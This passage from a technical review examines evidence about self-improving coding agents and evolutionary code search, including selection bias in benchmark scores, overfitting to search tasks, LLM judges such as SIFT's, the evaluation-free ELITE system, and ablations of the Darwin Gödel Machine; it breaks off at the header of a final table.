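Here $K$ is the number of candidates, $e$ is the random error in each score, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true abilities. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. With 80 equally able agents, $s$ is zero and the overstatement is 15 points, as before. If the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the overstatement falls to about 8 points, because a high score is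 then more likely to reflect real ability.

The error $e$ includes only luck that differs between candidates. If all the agents take the same tasks, an easy set raises everyone's score without helping any one agent win. Suppose every agent always solves 19 of the 60 tasks, never solves 31, and has an even chance on each of the other 10. The average is still 40%, but only those ten tasks can make the agents' scores differ. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the luckiest of 80 agents gets about 46%.

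Hu and Tang measured how much the score used for selection overstated accuracy in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers also scored the results on 600 *held-out* items, which had played no part in choosing or changing the instructions. When the loop used 16 items for selection, its final score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before these runs, which makes the result more convincing, but they tested only instructions, not coding agents.

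Another experiment started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points on a question-sorting task and 14.1 points on sorting bank customers' queries, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A log of scores from such a loop would show steady progress even though held-out accuracy had not improved.

The bias tends to grow with the number of candidates, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds for searches over prompts and programs, but it can stay small even with many candidates. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measures it in software that chooses among ordinary machine-learning models. Choosing by the test score overstated accuracy by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 points with 80.

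### When the search learns the test

Apart from luck, a score can be too high because an agent that sees its score and revises its work can gradually fit the work to that particular test. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to find a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. It had results from six models, and the evaluator tested each method by leaving out one of the six at a time. Over 34 candidate methods, the average error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a small test, but the agent had clearly not learned to predict new models nearly as well as its score suggested.

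Searching through more candidates can also make the chosen one worse, because the search is more likely to come across a candidate that the evaluator badly overrates. *The Little Scientist* (2026) tested this with independent solutions to a genomics problem, choosing the one with the highest score on a quick test and then scoring it on the full benchmark. In one pool of solutions, the full score fell as the number of candidates grew, because the solution with the highest quick score was defective. In a second pool without such a solution, choosing from more candidates helped at first and then stopped making a difference.

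### The gap between 38.0% and 30.7%

The DGM's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks. The full benchmark includes those 50, so the gap between the search tasks and the other tasks is probably larger than 7.3 points. If the agent solved the same 19 search tasks again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%.

Selection explains at least part of this gap. Three other explanations are possible:

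- The agent may have been unlucky on the full benchmark or lucky on the 50 tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so an agent that nobody had selected could easily show a gap this large.
- The edits may fit the search tasks too closely, because the model that proposed them had read records of failures on those tasks.
- The 50 tasks may be easier. The starting agent scored about 14% on both sets, so the 50 weren't noticeably easier for a weak agent, but they could still suit a stronger one.

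The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but the improvement persists on the new tasks. By the same calculation, the starting agent solved about 14% of the other 175 tasks, so the best agent solved about twice as many.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their two best agents, each on the benchmark not used in its search. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against the starting agent's 14.2%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, which is nearly four standard errors. The agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the starting agent's 20.0%, a gap of only about one standard error on 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of general skill, but only the first is strong evidence.

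### Do evolved scaffolds work on new tasks?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that evolving a scaffold did not raise the average score on held-out tasks, which was 63.2% before and after. They divided Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for evolving the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 test tasks, though, the experiment could have missed a real gain of several points. The researchers also suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for better scaffolds, because a simple command-line tool is enough for most of the tasks that models can solve.

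*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) covers 11 models and three methods for evolving scaffolds. Scores on the search tasks rose by a statistically significant amount in 21 combinations of model, method and task. Overfitting or extra computing per task explained a large share of these gains, and the gains often failed to carry over to held-out tasks. A statistically significant gain on the search tasks makes luck a less likely explanation, but it is not enough to verify a change, because the edits may still work only on those tasks.

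*Raven* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Evolved scaffolds improved held-out scores, averaged over three attempts per task, on all seven benchmarks tried. If the scaffolds made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, all seven scores would improve by chance only about once in 128 times. One of the seven was a version of Terminal-Bench, so the choice of benchmark can't fully explain why Wang, Zhu and colleagues found nothing. The two studies also used different models and search methods, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

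The choice of search tasks may also affect how far a score can be trusted. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) proposes drawing each batch from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work on several kinds of task. It also uses separate held-out tasks and five more benchmarks that play no part in the first stage of the search. An edit that helps only with one project's test commands would then be less likely to be kept.

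### What better evidence costs

A stricter rule for accepting changes didn't work in Hu and Tang's experiments. On the question-sorting task, two models' real improvement was 7 and 12 points smaller when changes had to pass a standard significance test than when the higher-scoring version was kept. Modest gains are rarely statistically significant on a small test, so the rule rejects good changes along with bad ones.

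A noisy score can still be useful during the search. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that evolves prompts. On question sorting, its real gain was about 19 points whether it used 16 or 256 items to choose between candidates, and the smaller set left more of its budget for trying new prompts. But with 16 items, GEPA's own score showed a gain of 38.8 points, so the researchers needed other data to measure the real gain.

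Testing on fresh tasks, which the loop has never used for selection, gives a more accurate estimate of a gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 such items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop normally uses, and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take several hundred items. That gets expensive with coding agents, since testing one agent on 140 fresh SWE-bench tasks costs about $800 at the DGM's prices. The tasks also stop being fresh once their results influence which agent the search edits next.

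Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of the model's randomness on the score. In the example with ten uncertain tasks, testing each agent four times would halve the standard deviation from 2.6 points to 1.3. But repeated runs on Django tasks can't show how well an agent does on other projects. Repeating the entire search would show how much its results depend on luck, but for the DGM on SWE-bench each repeat would cost another $22,000.

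Paired comparisons are much cheaper. If two agents take the same tasks, the ones that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. Let $q$ be the share of tasks on which their results differ and $\Delta$ the true difference in their success rates. The standard error of the measured difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the better agent solves 10% of tasks and only the other solves 5%. Then $q$, the share of tasks on which their results differ, is 15%, and $\Delta$, the gap between their scores, is 5 percentage points. About 240 tasks are enough for the gap to be twice its standard error, compared with nearly 800 when each agent takes separate tasks. To make the paired comparison, researchers only have to save each agent's result on every task. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) notes that Miller had already called for paired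 comparisons and standard errors in 2024. Pairing doesn't remove selection bias, so the winner of 80 paired comparisons still needs a fresh test.

Researchers can measure the final result on tasks they set aside and use only once, after the search has ended. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks for the search and keeps the other 450 for this test. Testing on 450 tasks keeps the standard error to at most 2.4 points, but leaves far fewer tasks for the search. If the developers change the system after a disappointing result and test it again on the same 450 tasks, those tasks have influenced the system, so the new score is no longer an independent check.

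## Can an agent improve itself with fewer tests, or none?

Tests make up most of the cost of these searches. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), having a model edit the agent cost $0.12 and took 0.19 hours of processor time. Running the new agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours, so the test cost 50 times as much as the edit.

### A judge that compares agents

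Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, gives an LLM judge the source code of two agents and asks which is likely to perform better. The judge receives no benchmark tasks or test results. Each comparison costs about four cents, and SIFT compares a new agent with at most ten of the strongest agents in the archive, so judging a new agent costs up to $0.44, about a fourteenth of what it costs to test one.

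SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The model gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i > 0$, and the chance that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

Suppose a judge compares edits A and B four times and prefers A three times. It also compares B and C three times and prefers B twice. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit both results exactly, since $6/(6+2) = 3/4$ and $2/(2+1) = 2/3$. They also predict that A would beat C with probability $6/(6+1)$, or about 86%, even though the judge never compared those two.

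SIFT compares any two agents at most once, so an agent may have one win and no losses. Its best-fitting strength would then be infinite. SIFT prevents this by adding the same small number of imaginary wins to each side of every pair. For example, suppose A beats B once, B beats C once, and each side of every pair gets half an imaginary win. The strengths of A, B and C are then about 1.55, 0.91 and 0.54, and A's chance of beating C is 74%.

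When SIFT chooses a parent, it combines the judge's ranking with the ranking by test score. Agent $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(r_b(i) + r_a(i))}}{1 + v_i}$$

Here $r_b$ is its place in the judge's ranking, $r_a$ is its place by test score (both counted from 0 for the best), and $v_i$ is the number of times SIFT has already chosen it. Dropping one place in either ranking divides the weight by about 2.7.

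SIFT still runs real tests. It first tries each new agent on four tasks and discards any that fail this check. The rest join a queue for the 50-task test, where higher-ranked agents go first. While an agent waits, the search uses its parent's test score in place of its own, so the agent can have children before its own test is finished. At the end, SIFT returns the agent with the highest test score. Fu and colleagues mention skipping the test for agents that the judge ranks low, but only as future work.

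### What SIFT saves

With two Qwen models, one to solve the tasks and a larger one to write the edits, SIFT scored slightly higher than the earlier systems and used less processor time:

| System | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | – |
| DGM | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 30.5% | 347 |
| SIFT, larger Qwen model as judge | 31.1% | 224 |
| SIFT, GPT-5.4 as judge | 32.0% | 188 |

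Each SIFT run took about seven hours and cost about $34 in model fees, far less than a DGM run. SIFT's lead over the HGM is too small to mean much, especially since the HGM's 30.5% seems to come from a smaller set of tasks. SIFT's scores are for the full benchmark, including the 50 tasks used in the search.

With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT started from the DGM's first agent and reached 35.1%, compared with the DGM's 30.7%. Three more SIFT runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, so the lead doesn't depend on one lucky run. The original SIFT run created at most 30 new agents, while the DGM's created 80. Fu and colleagues report in one place that the SIFT run cost $150 and used 42 CPU-hours, and in another that it cost $87 and used 59 CPU-hours.

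The judge accounts for only part of this saving. A run without it scored 29.8%, nearly as high as the DGM. Fu and colleagues found that most of the gain in speed came from editing and testing in parallel. The best result used GPT-5.4 as the judge, a stronger model than the ones that wrote the edits and solved the tasks. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as the judge, the score was 31.6%.

On Terminal-Bench, the judge chose better than the test did. Fu and colleagues took the top agents from two searches and ran each one three times on all 89 tasks:

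| Agent | Search test | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest test score, search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest test score, search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The two agents with the highest test scores were no better than the starting agent, as can happen when a search picks the top scorer on a noisy test. The judge had found two faults in one of them by reading its code. A new checking step was off by default, so it would probably do nothing, and the terminal tool was described as keeping its state between commands but started afresh each time. The result comes from one search of each kind, but the judge's ranking of 20 agents also agreed fairly well with their full scores (rank correlation 0.72).

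A weaker judge, GPT-5, did almost as well over the whole list (0.71), but it ordered only half the pairs in its own top five correctly, no better than chance. Judging from each agent's full files also worked better than judging from only the list of changes, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.40 on Polyglot.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may miss a fault for the same reason that the model writing the edit did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a multiple-choice leaderboard on which two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random errors would match a third of the time.

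Something similar happens with code, and adding judges only partly helps. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16.4% of a set of wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), four judges already in industrial use found only about 45% to 63% of the errors in 100 generated COBOL programs. With hints from a conventional code checker, the best judge found 74%.

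*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges are also more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people. This matters less in SIFT, where a model wrote both versions and the judge only has to rank them. In SIFT's first Qwen run, the same model wrote and judged the edits, and replacing the judge with GPT-5.4 solved only two more of the 225 tasks. Sharing a model did no obvious harm, but an effect could easily be missed with only one run of each kind.

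*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that a judge misses defects when the evidence for them lies in surroundings it can't observe. Acting automatically on the judge's reports can be worse than doing nothing, so the paper recommends checking repairs with something outside the loop. In SIFT, the benchmark provides that check.

### ELITE: no benchmark tasks during the search

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, remove the benchmark from the search altogether. Schmidhuber and several other developers of the HGM worked on their system, ELITE. It has no archive, only a current agent, which it tries to replace ten times:

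1. A model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness in the code.
2. The agent makes each improvement in a separate copy of itself.
3. Scripts check that each copy compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
4. The agent reads a summary of every copy and the full changes in the most promising ones. It decides which ideas work together and writes them into one new version of the original code.
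5. Scripts check the new version more strictly, including a short trial of its main routine. If it fails, the current agent stays.

The fourth step can combine changes that a search would otherwise have to choose between. In one round, one copy had a new terminal tool that reported whether a command had failed but timed out on long output. Another copy could read long output but didn't report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output and the correct error code.

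Ren and colleagues tested the final agents on three sets of tasks. The first was the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the DGM and the HGM had used to guide their searches. The other two were sets of 50 tasks, one from SWE-bench Verified and one from Polyglot, that none of the searches had used. The table gives averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Task runs in search | Hours | Cost |
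|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE scored almost as high as the DGM and the HGM on the tasks those two had used in their searches, and higher on tasks new to all three. The DGM and the HGM gained more than 25 points on Pro but almost nothing elsewhere, which suggests that their edits were fitted to the search tasks. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again came first on both new sets, but led by only about one task on Verified. The time savings depend partly on how many jobs each system ran at once, so the costs are a better comparison.

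Much of the gain on Pro may have been easy to get. In one run, six of the seven copies in the first successful round scored between 76.7% and 83.3% after just one change. The starting agent may have had a weakness that many different edits could fix, or its score of 60.0% may have been low by chance. In a single run, ELITE also improved a more established agent, mini-swe-agent, from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro with Claude Opus 5.5, and by 8 and 6 points on the other two sets.

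ELITE can't detect when a change makes the agent worse. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, it accepted five new versions, two of which lowered the score on Pro. The script checks prevent worse damage. Without them, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

Ren and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing among the seven copies, with one run each. When they tested every copy on 30 Pro tasks and kept the best, the final agent scored 91.7% on Pro, but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. When they used SIFT-style comparisons without any task tests, it scored 85.0% on Pro and 72.0% on Verified, but only 46.0% on Polyglot, 18 points below the starting agent. They could detect that drop only by testing the agent on separate tasks. ELITE removes about 800 task runs from the search, but Ren and colleagues still needed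 160 tasks to evaluate each final agent.

### Written values in place of detailed instructions

An agent that can see its score must still decide whether to adjust its current method or try a new one. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tests whether a short statement of values influences such choices. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, worked on a *solver*, a program for one task, over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Only the files it saved carried over between sessions. The agent could write new tools but couldn't change its own scaffold, so this is self-improvement in a looser sense than in the DGM.

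The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Each statement was about 135 words long. Two statements served as controls, one saying that the agent had no values and the other describing pleasures such as birdsong and late-afternoon light. Liang and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each task with each of the six statements. The agent could score its solver on development data, and a separate scorer later tested every saved version of the solver on held-out data. The table gives average final scores, where higher is better.

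| Task | Openness | Conservation | No values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: draw a shape that encloses the right points | 571,927 | 511,544 | 550,220 |
| Pack circles into a square | 4.85 | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| Match records of the same product | 66.7 | under 59.4 | 63.7 |
| Play the tile game 2048 | 120,805 | 113,244 | 126,177 |
| Find formulas that fit data | 4.34 | 3.57 | 3.32 |
| Play a harder version of Tetris | 223.0 | 191.7 | 200.1 |

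Openness had the highest average on every task except 2048, where self-enhancement led. Over all six tasks, an openness run beat a no-values run about 69% of the time and a conservation run about 79% of the time. On individual tasks, its lead over no values was statistically significant only on ALE-Bench and circle packing. Liang and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. For instance, runs given the text about birdsong did significantly worse than no-values runs on 2048.

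The values also changed the programs. On all six tasks, openness produced longer and more complex solvers on average. On ALE-Bench, every conservation run kept a search based on columns, while every openness run adopted a different method.

These "values" are partly advice on how to search. The openness statement recommends bold changes and pursuing several approaches at once, while the conservation statement includes "a solved problem is done: bank it and stop". That probably explains why an agent with 15 sessions does worse after reading the conservation statement. The effect of the advice also depends on the model and the task. The advantage of openness over conservation persisted with Claude Sonnet but disappeared with the weaker Claude Haiku. When the agent could only tune a fixed game engine for 2048, the values made much less difference.

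Agents didn't write better values for themselves. On ALE-Bench, when they could revise their value statements in every session, openness runs did worse, conservation runs did better, and the spread between the versions shrank to about a third of what it had been.

The circle-packing results show why the separate scorer mattered. On the 37 sizes the agents could practice on, the best openness runs matched or beat the published record for 31, and the best no-values runs for 32. On 38 unseen sizes, where each solver had only 60 seconds of processor time, the openness solvers matched or beat the record for 35, and the no-values solvers for 20.

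## How much of the measured gain comes from self-improvement?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points, but the system did more than rewrite itself. It also tried 80 new versions, kept an archive of the ones that worked, and took its ideas for changes from o1. Some of its edits gave the agent extra attempts at each task, which can raise a score without making the agent better at programming. Researchers can find out how much a part contributes by removing it and running the search again.

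### The Darwin Gödel Machine with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of their system. In the first, the improver is fixed, so the original agent, with its crude file tool, writes every edit. The agents it edits still get better at the benchmark and the archive still grows, but an agent that gains a better file tool never uses it to write the next edit. The second version always edits the highest-scoring agent, as SICA does. The third has no archive, so each working child replaces its parent.

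| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed improver, the search still gains 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. A weak agent carries out o1's requests, and the search builds on the results that work. More than half of the gain therefore doesn't require self-improvement, which leaves 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot for self-modification.

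These contributions aren't additive. Always choosing the best parent reduces the gain about as much as keeping the improver fixed. Without an archive, an agent that rewrites itself gains only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, probably because a bad edit damages the agent that has to make the next one. Self-modification seems worthwhile only when the search can return to an earlier version. The table omits a version with neither an archive nor self-modification, so we can't tell from it how much the archive helps a fixed improver.

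The fixed improver is also a weak baseline, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the starting agent small. A fixed improver such as OpenHands, which has a good file tool from the start, might have closed some of the gap. That part of the 11-point gap would then come from having a competent improver, whether or not it had improved itself. None of the three controls tests this.

### Do the 11 points exceed the noise?

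The table of results gives no task counts, but the percentages reveal most of them. On SWE-bench, 39.0% must be 78 of 200 tasks, because no whole number out of 60 gives that figure. The full system solved 100 of 200. (The 39.7% fits neither 60 nor 200 tasks, so a result or two may be missing. It would fit 79 of 199.)

If the two agents had taken separate random sets of 200 tasks, the gap between them would have a standard error of 4.9 points. The 11-point gap would then be 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 21 points. The agents took the same tasks, so the comparison is probably more precise. If their results differed on a quarter of the tasks, for example, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Luck with the tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the agents solved 19 and 14 of 50 tasks, a gap of about one standard error,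 which luck could easily explain.

But each of these figures comes from a single run, and a second run might have found a better or worse agent. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system, and only on Polyglot. The three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores of 38%, 42% and 42% would produce those figures. An 11-point gap between two SWE-bench runs would be convincing if runs there varied as little, but three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 1 to 14 points. On Polyglot, the one run with a fixed improver scored below all three runs of the full system, which would happen a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

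The share of children that can still edit code is more direct evidence about self-modification. In the full SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 could, compared with 26 of 80 when the improver was fixed. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors if the edits are independent, but they may not be, because children of the same parent can share its faults. The result suggests that the evolved agents had become better at editing themselves. However, the version without an archive also rewrote itself, and its children could still edit code at only the same rate as the fixed improver's.

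The full run also cost more, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the fixed improver and the version without an archive. The difference would have paid for a second run of the fixed improver, giving it another chance to find a good agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stalls, and the fixed improver's gains did taper off early. But they don't report how well it would have done with the same budget.

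Taken together, the results make it likely that self-modification helped on SWE-bench. They leave the size of its contribution very uncertain.

### Simple sampling in place of evolution

The fixed improver still worked inside a complex search, and simpler searches often do just as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared evolutionary systems with two basic methods. In one of them, *independent sampling*, a model answers the same prompt many times without seeing its other answers, and the best program is kept.

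In *batch sampling*, the model writes a batch of programs, and the next prompt includes a few of them with their scores. For the mathematics problems, each batch had 20 programs, and the method picked three for the next prompt at random from those that had run successfully. After ten batches, it started over from scratch. Batch sampling lets the model build on earlier work, but it has no islands, no archive and no preference for high-scoring programs until it picks the final winner.

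The table shows how often each method matched or beat a purpose-built system on the same budget. AIDE is a program-search system designed for machine-learning competitions.

| Problems | Opponent | Budget for each problem | Independent sampling | Batch sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the AlphaEvolve paper | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 optimization problems (ALE-Bench) | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
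| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Independent sampling did badly in the competitions, and both methods needed an added debugging step there because first attempts almost never ran. The comparison on the mathematics problems used one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of those results could change on a repeat. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier workshop version by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reports that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. The later paper reports four, so such rankings evidently depend a lot on the setup.

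Batch sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, it found 438 spheres, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so its search method may not explain the gap.

How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search. In one problem, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain constant as small as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow the function more terms and make the calculation more stable. With this version, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

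Advice in the prompt can also make a search look better than it is. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its own expert prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The expert prompt made both sampling methods worse, perhaps because its warnings were about mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt may therefore measure the advice rather than the search.

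### Evolved scaffolds against a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues also tested scaffolds for competition mathematics, which are closer to self-improving agents. ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling each designed scaffolds for the small model GPT-4.1-nano, using the 30 questions from AIME 2024 repeated three times. The researchers compared the winning scaffolds with one that needs no search, which asks the model the question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

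Every automatically designed scaffold did worse than the majority vote on AIME 2025. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% from one year's questions to the next, compared with about 5% for the majority vote. The scaffolds also scored lower on the original questions in ten new evaluations of each, so the searches had picked them partly because of lucky scores. After this retesting, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. When the researchers retested promising scaffolds during the search, independent sampling found one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

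This matters for the DGM because its best SWE-bench agent writes up to three candidate fixes and chooses among them. None of Zhang and colleagues' controls gives the starting agent three attempts at each task, so some of the 30-point gain may come from the extra attempts, which a programmer could easily have added by hand.

### How builders have responded

Some of the people who built evolutionary systems also contributed to the evidence against those systems. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve. Robert Lange, who is first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper and also an author of the DGM paper, helped with the comparison runs. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AlphaEvolve. That team found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements when each experiment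 cost hundreds of dollars. This result weakens the objection that evolution is only useful with larger budgets.

The AlphaEvolve team got worse results when they removed evolution and had the model restart from the original program every time. That setup is closest to independent sampling. Batch sampling builds on earlier programs, and it did better than independent sampling on the mathematics problems and in the competitions. Both sets of results fit the view that showing the model earlier programs helps the search, while the method for choosing which programs to show may add little.

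*The Little Scientist* reports a harsher test of whether an agent benefits from its own earlier attempts. Its author had built an agent that followed the scientific method, with written hypotheses, predictions and reviews of each result, and it wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that beat a standard tool. He then compared ten variants of the loop with one-shot attempts by the same model, in a test he had planned in advance. Seven variants did no better than the one-shot attempts, and the full method did worse while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best variant was a bare loop that showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. This is one author's work on one problem, but it agrees with the other evidence that elaborate procedures can use more tokens without making an agent much more capable.

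### What a search changes

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* presents EvoTrace, which contains complete records of 121 runs. These records show how each search reached its final score, which the score alone can't show. The runs used five models and four open systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX). Each run had 100 rounds to work on one of six mathematics tasks or one of ten programming problems from ALE-Bench. An LLM judge sorted every edit into one or more of nine types.

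| Edit type | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Tuning | Change the cooling rate in a random search |
| Local refinement | Add a bonus to an existing scoring rule |
| Architectural change | Replace a trial of many sizes with a formula |
| Composition | Add a swap move to an existing search |
| Efficiency | Sort only the part of a list that matters |
| Bug fix | Check whether a helper function failed |
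| Pruning | Delete the last phase of the program |
| Refactor | Move a definition without changing what the code does |
| External dependency | Import a library for numerical optimization |

Tuning edits were the most common type, but other edits were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were about 1.6 times as high for efficiency edits and architectural changes, and 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed a library. The last figure comes from only 104 edits, and library changes were the only type on which the judge agreed poorly with a human reviewer.

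Most edits did not lead to the best program. Out of 100 rounds, the chain of edits from the first program to the best one was typically six edits long in mathematics and four in ALE-Bench. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines restored something that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds before. In one run, edits twice deleted and restored the line setting a cooling rate to 0.99992.

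The main text describes the lines counted in the 30% figure as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the figure also counts comments, blank lines and lines where only a number has changed. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is expected because deleted lines accumulate with every round.

### How much plain tuning can do

If many edits only adjust numbers, an ordinary tuning program should be able to replace them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* tests this by taking a program from the middle of a run and changing nothing but its numbers. Let $s_0$ be the program's structure, with the numbers left open. The *tuning gap* is

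$$\Delta(s_0) = f^{*}_{\text{evo}} - f^{*}_{\text{BO}}(s_0)$$

Here $f^{*}_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score the whole evolutionary run reached, and $f^{*}_{\text{BO}}(s_0)$ is the best score from tuning alone. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning alone did at least as well as the whole run.

A model first picked the numbers worth changing in each program, typically six. Bayesian optimization then tuned them over 24 trials. It tried eight random settings, fitted a statistical model of how the numbers affect the score, and used that model to choose the other 16. Tuning improved 22 of 36 mid-run programs. The researchers compared 15 tuned programs with the best program at the end of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry task, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

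So on these tasks, the later rounds of evolution achieved little that low-compute parameter tuning couldn't. The earlier rounds may have mattered more, because they had already built the structure that the tuning started from. The result is also weak evidence about the DGM, because replacing a whole-file editor with one that changes a single passage is a structural change that tuning the old tool's parameters couldn't produce.

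### Gains that vanish on private tests

On ALE-Bench, a search uses a public score, while the real contest used private tests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* scored programs from 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. It found that the private score improved along with the public one in nine cases, got worse in nine, and did not change in twelve. Some of the losses were only a few rating points, but others were much larger. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although ShinkaEvolve's public score had gone up.

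According to the paper's summary, two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but its table implies that three did: EvoX (three of eight), OpenEvolve (three of nine) and ShinkaEvolve (two of six). Each system had too few problems for these counts to rank the systems, but they show that a rising public score was a poor predictor of the private score.

### The same scaffold with another model

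The underlying model is the remaining source of gains. Zhang and colleagues put different models into their first agent and their best agent, without any further search. The SWE-bench figures cover 200 tasks, and the Polyglot figures cover the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | First agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
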